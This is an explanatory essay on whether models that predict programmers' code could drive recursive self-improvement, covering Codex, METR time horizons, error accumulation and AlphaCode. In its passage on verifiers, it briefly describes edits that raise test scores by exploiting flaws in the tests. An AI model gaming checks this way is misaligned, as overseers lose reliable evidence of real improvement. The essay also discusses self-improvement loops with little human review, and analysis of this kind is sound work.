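# Whether predicting a competent programmer's output leads to AI that improves its own code

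## The claim and the five premises it rests on

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems and thereby gets better at improving them further. One proposed route starts from the kind of model that completes code in a programmer's editor. If such a model predicts accurately enough what a skilled programmer would type next, it can be run to write programs, including those that define, train and operate AI systems. Whether this leads to AI that improves itself depends on several assumptions, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

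Take a half-written training script. An engineer has loaded a batch of text, passed it through a neural network and computed the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions were. The cursor sits on an empty line. A code-completion model that receives the file up to that point will very likely produce something like this:

```
optimizer.zero_grad()
loss.backward()
optimizer.step()
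```

The first line clears what remains from the previous batch. The second calculates how much each number in the network contributed to the error, and the third adjusts those numbers to reduce it. A careful engineer would probably next write code to save a copy of the network every thousand steps and measure the loss on text not used in training. A good completion model would write the same code, because files that begin this way tend to continue that way. Running the finished script trains a network, and nothing in the script prevents that network from being the next version of the completion model.

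The completion model is a next-token predictor. Training has fitted it to assign probabilities to the next small piece of text, called a token, given all the text before it. The probability it gives to a whole file of n tokens is then a product:

p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model so that it assigns high probability to files people wrote. To generate new text, a small program draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result.

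A language model that has had only this training is a base model. Developers usually add post-training, which trains the model further using instructions, human preferences or success at tasks. One form, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, rewards the model when its output passes an automatic check, such as a program's tests. This complicates the claim a little, because a system that learned part of its skill from passing tests is no longer just predicting a programmer.

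A model's weights are the numbers inside the network that training sets, and they store what the model has learned. There may be billions of them, and nobody can read them as they would a program. The training code is ordinary, human-readable software that defines the model and trains it. A scaffold is also ordinary software, which surrounds the model and gives it prompts, tools, memory and a working loop. A coding agent is a model in a scaffold that lets it read, write, run and test code over many steps. The completion model in the editor stops after offering its three lines, whereas an agent could run the script, read the error message, fix the mistake and start the training job.

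### The five premises

The claim has no canonical statement and no single author, but it comes apart fairly cleanly:

- Premise 1: Predicting a competent programmer well enough amounts to writing competent code.
- Premise 2: Enough of what makes an AI system capable is code, or comes out of running code.
- Premise 3: Later versions can keep and use what the system writes.
- Premise 4: Some available check can tell real improvements from changes that only look like them.
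- Premise 5: Each improvement helps the next enough for the process to continue.

Premise 1 looks almost true by definition, since a program that matches a good engineer's token for token is just as good. The doubt is about the words "well enough". A predictor can do well on average by getting common lines right, such as the three above, which are among the most common in training scripts, and still miss the rare line that everything else depends on. Public code also includes the work of bad programmers, so a model that predicts it accurately doesn't necessarily predict what good programmers would write.

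The problem with Premise 2 is the word "code". The programs that train large models can be short, as the essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2021, and a system that can write programs might well be able to edit one. But the model's ability ends up in its weights, which depend on data and computing power as well as on the program. The premise therefore says "or comes out of running code", which covers the weights but also means that a better program doesn't improve the AI until someone pays to run it.

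Premise 3 is easy to overlook because, with ordinary software, saving the file is enough to satisfy it. A language model's work often disappears. If a model corrects a function it wrote during a conversation, its successor gains nothing once the conversation ends. For the gain to carry over, it has to be stored in something that lasts, such as the scaffold, a library of tools, a set of training examples or new weights.

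Premise 4 requires a verifier, meaning the tests, benchmark, proof or human reviewer that determines whether code is good. An edit to a training script might help a small network but not a large one. It might also raise a test score by exploiting a flaw in the test. A process that keeps every high-scoring edit will keep some of these, and the next round will build on them.

Premise 5 concerns whether self-improvement continues or stalls. Suppose the first round adds 10 points to some measure of ability, the second adds 5, the third 2.5, and so on. The system improves itself in every round, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. For self-improvement to continue at a useful pace, the system's ability to find improvements has to grow at least roughly as fast as they get harder to find.

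If only Premise 5 failed, AI systems could still write most of the software for other AI systems. This would have large economic effects, but the process would not sustain itself. If Premise 4 failed, AI systems would do a lot of work, but it would be hard to tell what that work had achieved. None of the five premises requires the model to have the goal of improving itself, or even to represent that the script it is working on trains a model of its own kind. The premises are also compatible with a person starting each round.

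### From Good's argument to Codex

The general argument is much older than code models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. He pointed out that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument doesn't need separate support for Premise 1, because a machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity is already better than they are at programming. The hard part is getting the first such machine, and Good thought that designing it would take a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both.

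Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the theory of advanced AI, restated the idea in terms closer to software. In a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that he had invented the term "seed AI", which he defined as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. Such an AI would redesign itself to be more intelligent, use its new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it reached the limits of its hardware or became able to create nanotechnology. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) took as its default scenario a single seed AI designed for self-improvement.

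On LessWrong, a forum much concerned with AI risk, the entry *Seed AI* describes a program that would probably begin with minimal intelligence and improve over many iterations, with the right starting conditions as the key to success. A code predictor, by contrast, starts with considerable skill, learned from files that people wrote, and is not designed to improve itself. An AI whose intelligence lies in its source code can improve by editing that code, but a code predictor is a neural network, whose source code is mostly a recipe for producing the weights.

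In a message to the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky distinguished weak self-improvement, by which he meant learning, from strong self-improvement. He also distinguished deliberate changes to a mind's contents from deliberate changes to its source code. His examples of weak self-improvement involved an outside process that was already powerful and did not become more so, and he thought it unsafe to infer from them how fast a system that drives its own improvement would progress, either early or late.

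Models trained to predict text showed programming skill in 2020 and 2021. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, could write simple Python programs from a short English description, although nobody had explicitly trained it to generate code. This led Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) to build Codex, which they describe in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Codex is a GPT model trained further, still to predict the next token, on 159 gigabytes of Python files from public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub. With one attempt at each of 164 hand-written problems, the version with 12 billion weights wrote a working function for 28.8 percent of them, while GPT-3 solved none. The problems were small, and the Codex team expected a strong student who had just finished an introductory course to solve more of them than Codex did.

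Speculation followed the results closely. In July 2020 a LessWrong contributor who writes as orthonormal argued, in *Developmental Stages of GPTs*, that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 made it plausible that larger models of the same design would have transformative effects without any further conceptual breakthrough. Once Codex existed, a forum commenter reduced the self-improvement story to a loop:

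1. Run Codex on its own source code, with an instruction to improve the model's performance and efficiency.
2. Train a new version of Codex from the modified source.
3. Run tests and benchmarks, and if the new version is better, put it in place of the old one.
4. Go back to the start.

The commenter granted that Codex was nowhere near good enough for this, and that the benchmarks would have to include very difficult tasks so that they could still measure a system's progress as it improved. But the commenter saw no reason the loop would need a different kind of model.

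The loop depends on all five premises, and it also needs a lot of computing. Step 2 takes one line to write, but Chen and colleagues report that the original training of the 12-billion-weight GPT-3 took hundreds of petaflop/s-days, each of them a full day of computing at a million billion operations per second. The further training that turned it into Codex took a similar amount. Trying a single edit takes that much computing, so a loop that tries a thousand edits needs a thousand times as much, unless it tests them on small models and assumes that what helps a small model also helps a large one. Testing on small models takes far less computing, but it makes the loop rely heavily on the verifier.

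### Three things that go by the name of self-improvement

Much of what researchers call self-improvement has little to do with a loop of this kind. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorts them by what the system improves and who validates the improvement. The system may improve its behavior in use, its weights through training, the evaluator that defines "better", or the research process itself. A person may review every change or audit the results of an automatic check, or the system may generate, validate and apply its changes with no human review.

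The most modest case is revising an answer. A model drafts a function, the function fails a test, and the model writes a corrected draft. Its weights don't change, so the gain is lost when the episode ends. Even this kind of revision often needs external feedback. In their survey, Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without such feedback, and can make their answers worse by trying.

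Improving a tool goes further because the result lasts. A coding agent might rewrite part of its scaffold, such as the routine that searches a large codebase for the relevant file, and every later task would benefit. The survey calls the scaffold a "harness" and describes an agent's changes to its own harness as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. People can inspect these changes line by line, which they cannot do with weights. The model itself stays fixed, however, and how far it can get by rewriting its harness is an empirical question. A tool may also have nothing to do with making AI. An agent that speeds up a payroll program, for example, does not become better at improving software.

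In the recursive case, an agent improves the system that makes the improvements. It changes the training code, the training data or the evaluator, and produces a successor that is better at making such changes. LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement* entry defines the term as improving one's own ability to make self-improvements, then adds that each step will yield exponentially more improvement than the one before. That doesn't follow from the definition, because a system still fits it when each gain in its ability to improve itself is smaller than the last, as in the sequence that never reaches 20. Exponential growth is a strong form of Premise 5 and needs its own evidence.

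Chen and colleagues make a slightly different main distinction. They call a process bounded self-refinement if it improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, and open-ended recursive self-improvement if it changes the system together with the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed external anchor. The Codex loop has features of both. Its machinery changes because each new model writes the next round of edits, but the benchmarks remain as an anchor. The loop could be recursive in the ordinary sense and still stop once it reached the limit of what those benchmarks can measure, which is roughly why the commenter wanted them to be hard.

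Nearly all the papers in the survey are about bounded self-refinement, mostly with a person auditing the outcome of an automatic check. Only 139 of the 1,250 papers are about automated research, compared with 393 about improvement during use. These counts are rough because the sample favors recent and active topics, and a single annotator made and corrected the classifications. The survey also covers only what leading AI companies choose to publish about their internal work, which is probably the work most relevant to the claim.

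The axis of human review also helps in interpreting figures for the share of code that a model writes, which often come up in this debate. A company can have a model write most of its code, as Anthropic reports of its model Claude, while people still choose the projects and review the changes. These figures bear mainly on Premise 1 and don't show how much of the loop runs without people.

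## From predicting text to writing working programs

Premise 1 turns on the words "well enough", and the quantity that training reduces gives them a fairly exact meaning. For every token in a training file, the model has assigned some probability to the token the programmer actually typed. The training code takes the logarithm of that probability, flips its sign and averages the results over the file. This average is the cross-entropy loss:

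L = −(1/n) · [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

With natural logarithms, a token assigned a probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, one assigned 0.5 adds 0.69, and one assigned 0.01 adds 4.6. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power L and corresponds to the number of equally likely tokens in the model's prediction. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) compared models by their perplexity on unseen GitHub repositories, though it couldn't rule out that Codex had been trained on some of them.

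Suppose for now that all the files come from one competent programmer. A model's average loss per token on her code is then h + δ. The entropy, h, measures how unpredictable she is, for example in whether she names a variable `loss` or `batch_loss`, and no model's average loss can be lower than h. δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from hers. Since h is the same for every model, a lower loss on her code means a smaller δ.

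If δ is zero, the model's probabilities equal the programmer's. Since a file's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, sampling one token at a time then produces every possible file as often as she would have written it. The generated code would pass its tests as often as hers and contain bugs as often. In this case, Premise 1 follows from the definition.

Real predictors fall short of the limit. A standard result in information theory, Pinsker's inequality, bounds how much this can matter:

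| her pass rate − the model's pass rate | ≤ √(nδ / 2)

With δ = 0.0001 and a function of 200 tokens, the two pass rates differ by at most 10 percentage points. For a program of 10,000 tokens the bound is 71 points, which guarantees very little. Both bounds are worst cases, so the real gap may be much smaller. But nobody knows δ for a real model, because a measured loss gives only the sum h + δ, and h is also unknown.

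The loss also gives every token the same weight. It penalizes uncertainty between `loss` and `batch_loss` as much as the same uncertainty between `<` and `<=`, although only the second choice can break the program. The software engineer Steve Newman made a similar point in *Process vs. Product*, an essay written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's strongest model. In his example, a training text gives Paris as the capital of France. Writing "Rome" instead of "Paris" departs from the text by one word, and so does writing "capital city" instead of "capital". Training does not treat the false version as worse.

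Code also does not have to resemble the programmer's to work. In their paper on Codex, Chen and colleagues scored the model's solutions with BLEU, which measures how closely a text matches a reference text. The scores of working and broken solutions overlapped heavily, so a higher score did not reliably indicate a better program.

### How errors add up

A simple calculation seems to rule out long programs. If each token independently has a 0.1 percent chance of being a fatal error, such as an inverted condition, a program of n tokens has no fatal errors with probability 0.999ⁿ. That is 37 percent for 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000. Cutting the error rate tenfold only lets the model write programs about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

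In imitation learning, a system learns to act by copying an expert. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and J. Andrew Bagnell considered an imitator that errs with average probability ε in the situations the expert gets into, where each bad step adds a penalty of at most 1. They proved that over T steps the imitator's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, which allows the gap to grow with the square of the number of steps.

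The bound grows with the square of the task's length because one error can lead to others. The imitator has learned only from situations the expert reached, and one wrong step can take it to one the expert never encountered, where it may go wrong at every remaining step. So at each of T steps, it has a probability ε of making an error that results in as many as T bad steps. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound allows 10 bad steps, whereas errors that did no further damage would average 0.1. Doubling the task's length raises the bound to 40.

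A code model is in much the same position after it writes a line that no competent programmer would write, because it must then continue a file unlike most of those it learned from. Codex, for instance, tended to write worse code when its prompt contained subtle bugs.

The bound depends on the imitator being unable to get back on track. Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell (2011) later showed that the extra cost grows only in proportion to T if the imitator's error rate is low in the situations it reaches itself, and if a single wrong step never adds more than a fixed amount to what the expert would need to finish the job. For programming, it therefore matters whether the model can recover from its own mistakes.

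Running the code lets the model recover from mistakes. Suppose the 10,000-token program is split into ten functions of 1,000 tokens, each with a test that catches every fatal mistake, and the model writes up to ten drafts of each function, stopping when one passes. A single draft still works only 37 percent of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten drafts works is 99 percent, and all ten functions come out right about 90 percent of the time. On average, the model writes around 27 function drafts in total. Without tests, it would write about 22,000 drafts of the whole program before getting one right, and it couldn't tell which one was right.

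This arithmetic is too optimistic in assuming perfect tests and functions that fit together as soon as each one works. It is also too pessimistic, because a coding agent rarely starts from scratch after a failure. It can read the error message and change the faulty line. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found signs that this matters in practice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, its paper, attributes the growing length of the tasks that models complete mainly to greater reliability and adapting better to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use.

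The way a program draws tokens also affects the slip rate. Most sampling programs have a temperature setting, T, and raise each probability to the power 1/T before rescaling. At T = 0.2, if one token has a 10 percent chance and the only alternative has 90 percent, the less likely token comes up about once in 59,000 draws. This removes many slips, but only where the wrong token was the less likely one. Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was the best setting for one of their mid-sized models with one attempt per problem. With 100 attempts, the best setting was 0.8, because more varied drafts made it more likely that at least one would work.

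The assumption that drafts fail independently is also wrong, but it overstates the benefit of redrafting. Codex solved 28.8 percent of the problems in a set called HumanEval with one attempt at each. If every problem had carried that same chance of success, 100 attempts would have solved practically all of them, but they solved 70.2 percent. Chen and colleagues show three problems on which a single attempt worked with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. On the last of these, 100 attempts would all fail more often than not.

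METR found the same pattern in a much stronger model. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. Random errors at each step would produce mixed results on more of the tasks. Such a model more often fails because it can't do some part of the task at all, so repeated attempts help little.

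### Finished files and the work behind them

A model can repair its mistakes only if it has learned how, and public code is poor training for this because most published files show a program after someone got it working. Newman's main objection in *Process vs. Product* is that language models are trained on working code but not on the debugging that produced it. A programmer hunting a bug may guess at its source, add a line that prints an intermediate value, run the program, discard the guess and delete the line, leaving no trace of these steps in the finished file.

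Newman also observed that a person's next step is often not the next word. An import at the top of a file may be there because of a function that the programmer wrote an hour later. A model that generates the file from top to bottom has to produce the import before the function that explains it. A perfect predictor of finished files would manage this, so the objection is only about how hard it is to get close to perfect prediction when the model has to do in one pass what took the programmer many.

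One remedy is to predict a programmer's edits instead of the finished code. Newman described an internal tool that Google had trained on the sequence of edits its programmers made. Starting from a blank file and repeatedly predicting the next edit, the tool first built a working skeleton and then added features one at a time, changing earlier parts of the file when a new feature required it. But the training data recorded only the edits, not the programmers thinking, consulting notes or running the program to see what it did.

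Outside large companies even edits are hard to come by. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CursorCore*, wanted to train models to predict a programmer's next change from the earlier ones, and reported a significant lack of data on how people write code. They put together about 219,000 samples:

- 88,000 came from Git, the system in which programmers save successive versions of a project. On average these contained only 1.5 earlier snippets of code.
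- 60,500 came from sites where people submit solutions to programming problems and revise them until they pass. These had longer histories, with 3.8 earlier snippets on average, but the team dropped every sequence that never reached a correct answer.
- 70,900 had no human history behind them. Language models received a finished piece of code and made up the steps by which a novice, an intermediate or an expert programmer might have arrived at it.

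The models that Jiang and colleagues trained on this mixture beat others of similar size on a benchmark the team built by extending HumanEval. Models can evidently learn to predict edits. But Git commits tend to omit the dead ends, and a third of the samples are other models' simulations of programming. Neither source shows much of how someone debugs a large system over a day.

The other remedy Newman considered was to let a model attempt tasks repeatedly and strengthen whatever led to success. He wondered if anyone could find enough programming tasks for this, or good enough ways to judge the results. Developers have since done this on a large scale through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and current coding agents write, run and debug programs over many steps. His expectation that language models would turn out to be a side track now looks much weaker. But his complaint was about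 training on finished products alone, so the success of systems that also received other training does not refute it.

### What the record shows

Evidence from before 2025 is out of date on what current systems can do, but it is still useful here because the early models had little or no training beyond prediction.

Well before large language models existed, researchers knew that code was predictable. In *On the Naturalness of Software* (2012), Abram Hindle and colleagues used n-gram models, which estimate the next token by counting what followed the same few tokens elsewhere. They found code considerably more predictable than English and built a completion tool that improved on the suggestions of Eclipse, a widely used programming editor. These models could finish a line but could not keep a whole program coherent.

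Codex provided the first good evidence that better prediction brings working programs with it. Chen and colleagues measured the loss on Python code that they had kept out of training and found that it followed a power law:

L ≈ (N / 59,200,000)^−0.13

N is the number of weights, excluding those that encode the tokens. By this formula, ten times as many weights reduce the loss by about 26 percent. Going from 300 million weights to 12 billion should lower the loss from roughly 0.81 to 0.50. Over the same range, the share of HumanEval problems solved at the first attempt rose from 13.2 to 28.8 percent. The formula can't hold at every size, because it implies that the loss approaches zero as N grows, and programmers are never perfectly predictable.

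Another result in the same paper is less favorable to prediction. Chen and colleagues trained a variant on correct, self-contained functions, and it solved 37.7 percent of the problems with one attempt. They then had it write 100 solutions to each problem. Choosing the solution with the highest average log-probability under the model raised the figure to 44.5 percent, while choosing one that passed the tests raised it to 77.5 percent. So for many problems, the model had written a working solution that its own probabilities failed to pick out. The 77.5 percent is inflated, however, because the same tests both selected and scored the solutions.

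Each HumanEval problem involves writing a single short function. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a system a real bug report and the code for the whole project. The best model in the original paper solved about 2 percent of the problems. By the end of 2025, the leading systems were solving around 80 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that human reviewers had screened.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the benchmark to measure coding ability. It had audited 138 of the 500 problems, all ones that models often failed, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4 percent of those audited and 16 percent of the whole benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Near the top of the scale, a higher score might therefore only show that a system had guessed, or remembered, which of several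 correct solutions the tests would accept. The climb from 2 percent to around 80 is far too large for these flaws to explain, but small differences in score among the best systems were no longer good evidence of which was better at coding.

METR's time horizon is meant to be a scale without a fixed ceiling. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, normally six times each, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50 percent chance of success. It measures task difficulty, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

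*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives results of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there was little evidence of where its ability ended. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Lower estimates are more reliable. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger set of tasks, the new values mostly fell within the old confidence intervals.

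METR published new evaluations in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to The Information's account of them, as relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new suite has much longer tasks, so the old 16-hour limit probably no longer applies as it stood. But most of the human times in the new suite are estimates rather than measurements, so any error in them also affects the calculated time horizon.

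Equal steps on this scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps multiply the length by ten. This also fits poorly with the simple model of accumulating errors, in which a task ten times as long gives an AI system about ten times as many chances to fail.

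METR's tasks may be unusually well suited to a system that makes mistakes and repairs them. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that every task is scored automatically, that no other agents take part, and that very few tasks penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges all of this. A task with clear criteria for success and little penalty for errors is close to the ideal case in the calculation with ten functions. An agent has fewer chances to recover when a mistake deletes data or goes unnoticed for a month.

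Figures from real work are indeed lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46 percent of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours. If errors occurred independently and at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would roughly square the success rate, giving 21 percent for the longer tasks. The agents did better than that, though people may well give them a long task only when it looks likely to succeed.

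In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used such data to estimate that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, the latter after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times as high. Part of the gap arises because METR times professionals who come to each task without background, as a new contractor would, while a company's own researchers already know the code and work faster. Naam puts that effect at no more than about a factor of ten, leaving much of the gap to be explained by messier work.

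No figure in this evidence separates how much of the progress since Codex came from prediction and how much came from later training. Codex learned to program purely by predicting text, so prediction alone can produce short working functions. By contrast, the horizon on METR's scale grew about 18-fold between o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, and Claude Opus 4.6, when developers were relying heavily on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It saw no similar speed-up on a benchmark whose setup had not been a focus of reinforcement learning, though it had too little earlier data to be confident. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that MIT Technology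 Review also credits reinforcement learning with driving the gains in coding and mathematics.

This evidence doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, because models with more of it also tended to have better prediction training and better scaffolds. A proper comparison would run a base model and its post-trained version in the same scaffold on the same long tasks. Until someone does that for a leading model, the evidence supports Premise 1 for short functions. For work that takes hours or days, it supports the claim that prediction combined with further training and tests can produce working programs.

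## Which programmer is predicted, and whether a predictor can do better

The bound on pass rates assumed that one competent programmer had written every file. Public code has millions of authors, among them students, experts in a hurry and people who paste in snippets they don't understand. An accurate predictor has to allow for all of them. If a stands for a kind of author, the best possible prediction is

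p(next token | text so far) = Σₐ p(a | text so far) · p(next token | a, text so far)

The prediction is an average over authors that gives more weight to the kinds of author that better explain the text so far. A network can approximate this average without storing a list of authors.

Suppose half of all files come from careful programmers, who put a bug in 10 percent of their functions, and half from careless ones, who put one in 50 percent. In an empty file, an ideal predictor writes a buggy function 30 percent of the time. If the first three functions in the file are buggy, the author is 125 times as likely to be careless as careful, and the same predictor writes a buggy function almost half the time. If the first three are clean, it does so 16 percent of the time.

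Chen and colleagues tested whether buggy examples make Codex write worse code. For each of 30 HumanEval problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error or a single wrong character. They then gave Codex a new problem preceded by three solved examples, either all correct or all subtly wrong. Codex wrote worse code after the wrong examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little.

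The trend with model size fits the formula. A model too weak to detect the bugs would write the same code after either set of examples, while a better predictor detects them and writes code to match the examples. The drop might instead have come from prompts so unlike the training data that the model performed worse on them. Chen and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub has plenty of code with such bugs.

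A harder test puts the bug inside the function that the model has to finish. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) compared four small models on problems adapted from HumanEval. The models solved 41 to 55 percent of the problems when given the first part of a correct solution, and 4 to 9 percent when given no partial code. When the first part contained a potential bug, they solved only 0.5 to 3 percent. It is less clear that this result comes from imitating careless authors, because the models seem mostly to have missed the bug. Their most common completions often stayed the same with or without it. A current coding agent could find the bug by running the function.

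### Asking for a better author

Developers can shift the mixture by labeling the training examples. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, on both correct and incorrect submissions. In the training set, 27 percent of the C++ submissions and 47 percent of the Python submissions were correct. A line above each problem labeled the submission that followed as correct or incorrect. When the team later used AlphaCode on new problems, they always set this label to correct. The model could therefore learn from incorrect submissions without imitating them when asked for a correct one.

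Another method is to select the data. The Codex variant trained on correct functions learned from about 10,000 contest and interview problems and 40,000 problems that Chen and colleagues extracted from working open-source projects. It outperformed plain Codex across model sizes, by an average of 6.5 percentage points on the first attempt. The team discarded any problem that Codex failed 100 times in a row, reasoning that it was either ambiguous or too difficult. The filter couldn't distinguish the two, so it may have removed some of the problems the model could have learned most from.

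Post-training on human preferences also changes the mix of programmers the model predicts. Reviewers compare pieces of code, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they prefer. This can reward qualities that tests miss, such as readability, but reviewers may also prefer code with a bug they haven't spotted.

An ideal predictor of submissions labeled "correct" would outperform every programmer it learned from, because no programmer submits only correct solutions. But it would have to solve every problem that any of them had solved. Predicting programmers' output can therefore require more ability than any one of them has.

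### Predicting an author and being one

Yudkowsky makes the general version of this argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Suppose a web page lists the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the primes. Whoever made the list only had to choose the primes and multiply them. A model reading from left to right sees the product first, so to predict the primes it has to factor the product, and no known practical method can do that for large enough primes. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to human error. Predicting which mistake a person will make requires understanding that person very well, even though making the mistake takes no special talent.

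Code repositories contain many such cases. A programmer may run a simulation for an hour and paste the result into a test file as the expected output. To predict that result, a model would have to work out what the simulation does. An engineer's log of a training run records how the loss changed after an edit to the training code, and a perfect predictor of such logs could forecast the outcome of experiments without running them. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives a similar example, credited to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which doctors write down the course of a disease that none of them understands. A model trained to predict their notes gets better at it by forming a theory of the disease.

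A critic in the comments accepted that human ability sets no ceiling on the task but objected that a task's difficulty is little evidence of what a system learns from it. Trying to predict winning lottery numbers, for example, doesn't make people able to do it. A network has limited computing power and reduces its loss wherever that is easiest. When a file contains a hash, a string of characters computed from other text and practically impossible to reverse, the easiest solution is to treat each character as random. The critic also thought that the simplest way to predict a person's systematic errors would often be to reproduce the process behind them, which would bring the predictor closer to imitation.

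Yudkowsky replied that he was only answering people who think training on human text cannot produce abilities beyond those of its writers. The two agreed that it can. The argument does not show how capable any actual model will become.

A model that could predict a programmer's bugs would reproduce them if someone simply sampled from its predictions. Getting better code than the programmer wrote requires changing how the program samples from the model or how developers train it.

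### Outvoting individual mistakes

If three programmers each make the wrong choice 10 percent of the time, independently of each other, at least two of them are wrong in only 2.8 percent of cases, so a majority vote is more reliable than any one of them. A predictor's probabilities roughly reflect how often the programmers who wrote its training code would make each choice, and sampling at a low temperature favors the most common choice, much as a majority vote does. If 70 percent of those programmers would write `<=` at some point and 30 percent would write `<`, sampling at a temperature of 0.2 produces `<` only about 1.4 percent of the time.

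*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) examines when low-temperature sampling lets a model outperform every expert in its training data. It proves that ordinary sampling can't do this if each question is equally likely to go to any of the experts, because the ideal predictor's expected score is then the average of the experts' scores. Low-temperature sampling can beat the best expert if the most common answer is right often enough. This happens with one expert who makes random slips, and also with several experts who each know one area and guess elsewhere, because the random guesses are spread across many answers and the correct one remains the most common.

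The assumption about who answers which question matters for code because database specialists write a large share of database code and graphics specialists write a large share of graphics code. A model that predicts both groups' code could be competent in more areas than either group, even with no change to the sampling.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They trained small networks to predict the text of games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or a view of the board. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, which nearly always selects the most probable move, the models trained on players up to 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not outperform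 those players.

The lower temperature raised the weakest model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points in an average position, but by more than 5 in some. This fits the idea that weaker players often play reasonably until a decisive moment, when they blunder in different ways. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 1500 model failed to improve because the players it was trained on varied less. In positions common enough to compare, the higher-rated datasets did contain a narrower range of moves.

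In programming, voting should help with typing slips and off-by-one errors. It can't correct a mistake that most programmers share, such as forgetting that a list might be empty, and a low temperature makes that mistake more frequent. Zhang and colleagues write that their result comes from removing errors and is not evidence of solutions beyond those of human experts. The vote also splits in code in a way it doesn't in chess, because two programmers with the same idea may write it in entirely different words.

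### Many attempts and a test

A test can find a good solution even when most of a model's attempts are wrong. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, 100 attempts include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The remaining difficulty is recognizing which attempt succeeded.

AlphaCode was an early use of this method. It generated up to millions of programs for each contest problem, half in Python and half in C++. The team allowed itself at most ten submissions, because the contest's rules for human participants discourage wrong answers. AlphaCode first discarded programs that failed the example tests in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99 percent of them but could still leave tens of thousands. A separate model then generated more inputs, and AlphaCode grouped together programs that gave identical outputs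 on all of them.

AlphaCode submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest. Li and colleagues found that this order worked best, perhaps because programs can be wrong in many ways, while correct programs behave alike. This is again a majority vote, but on the programs' behavior, so two correct programs count together even if their code looks different.

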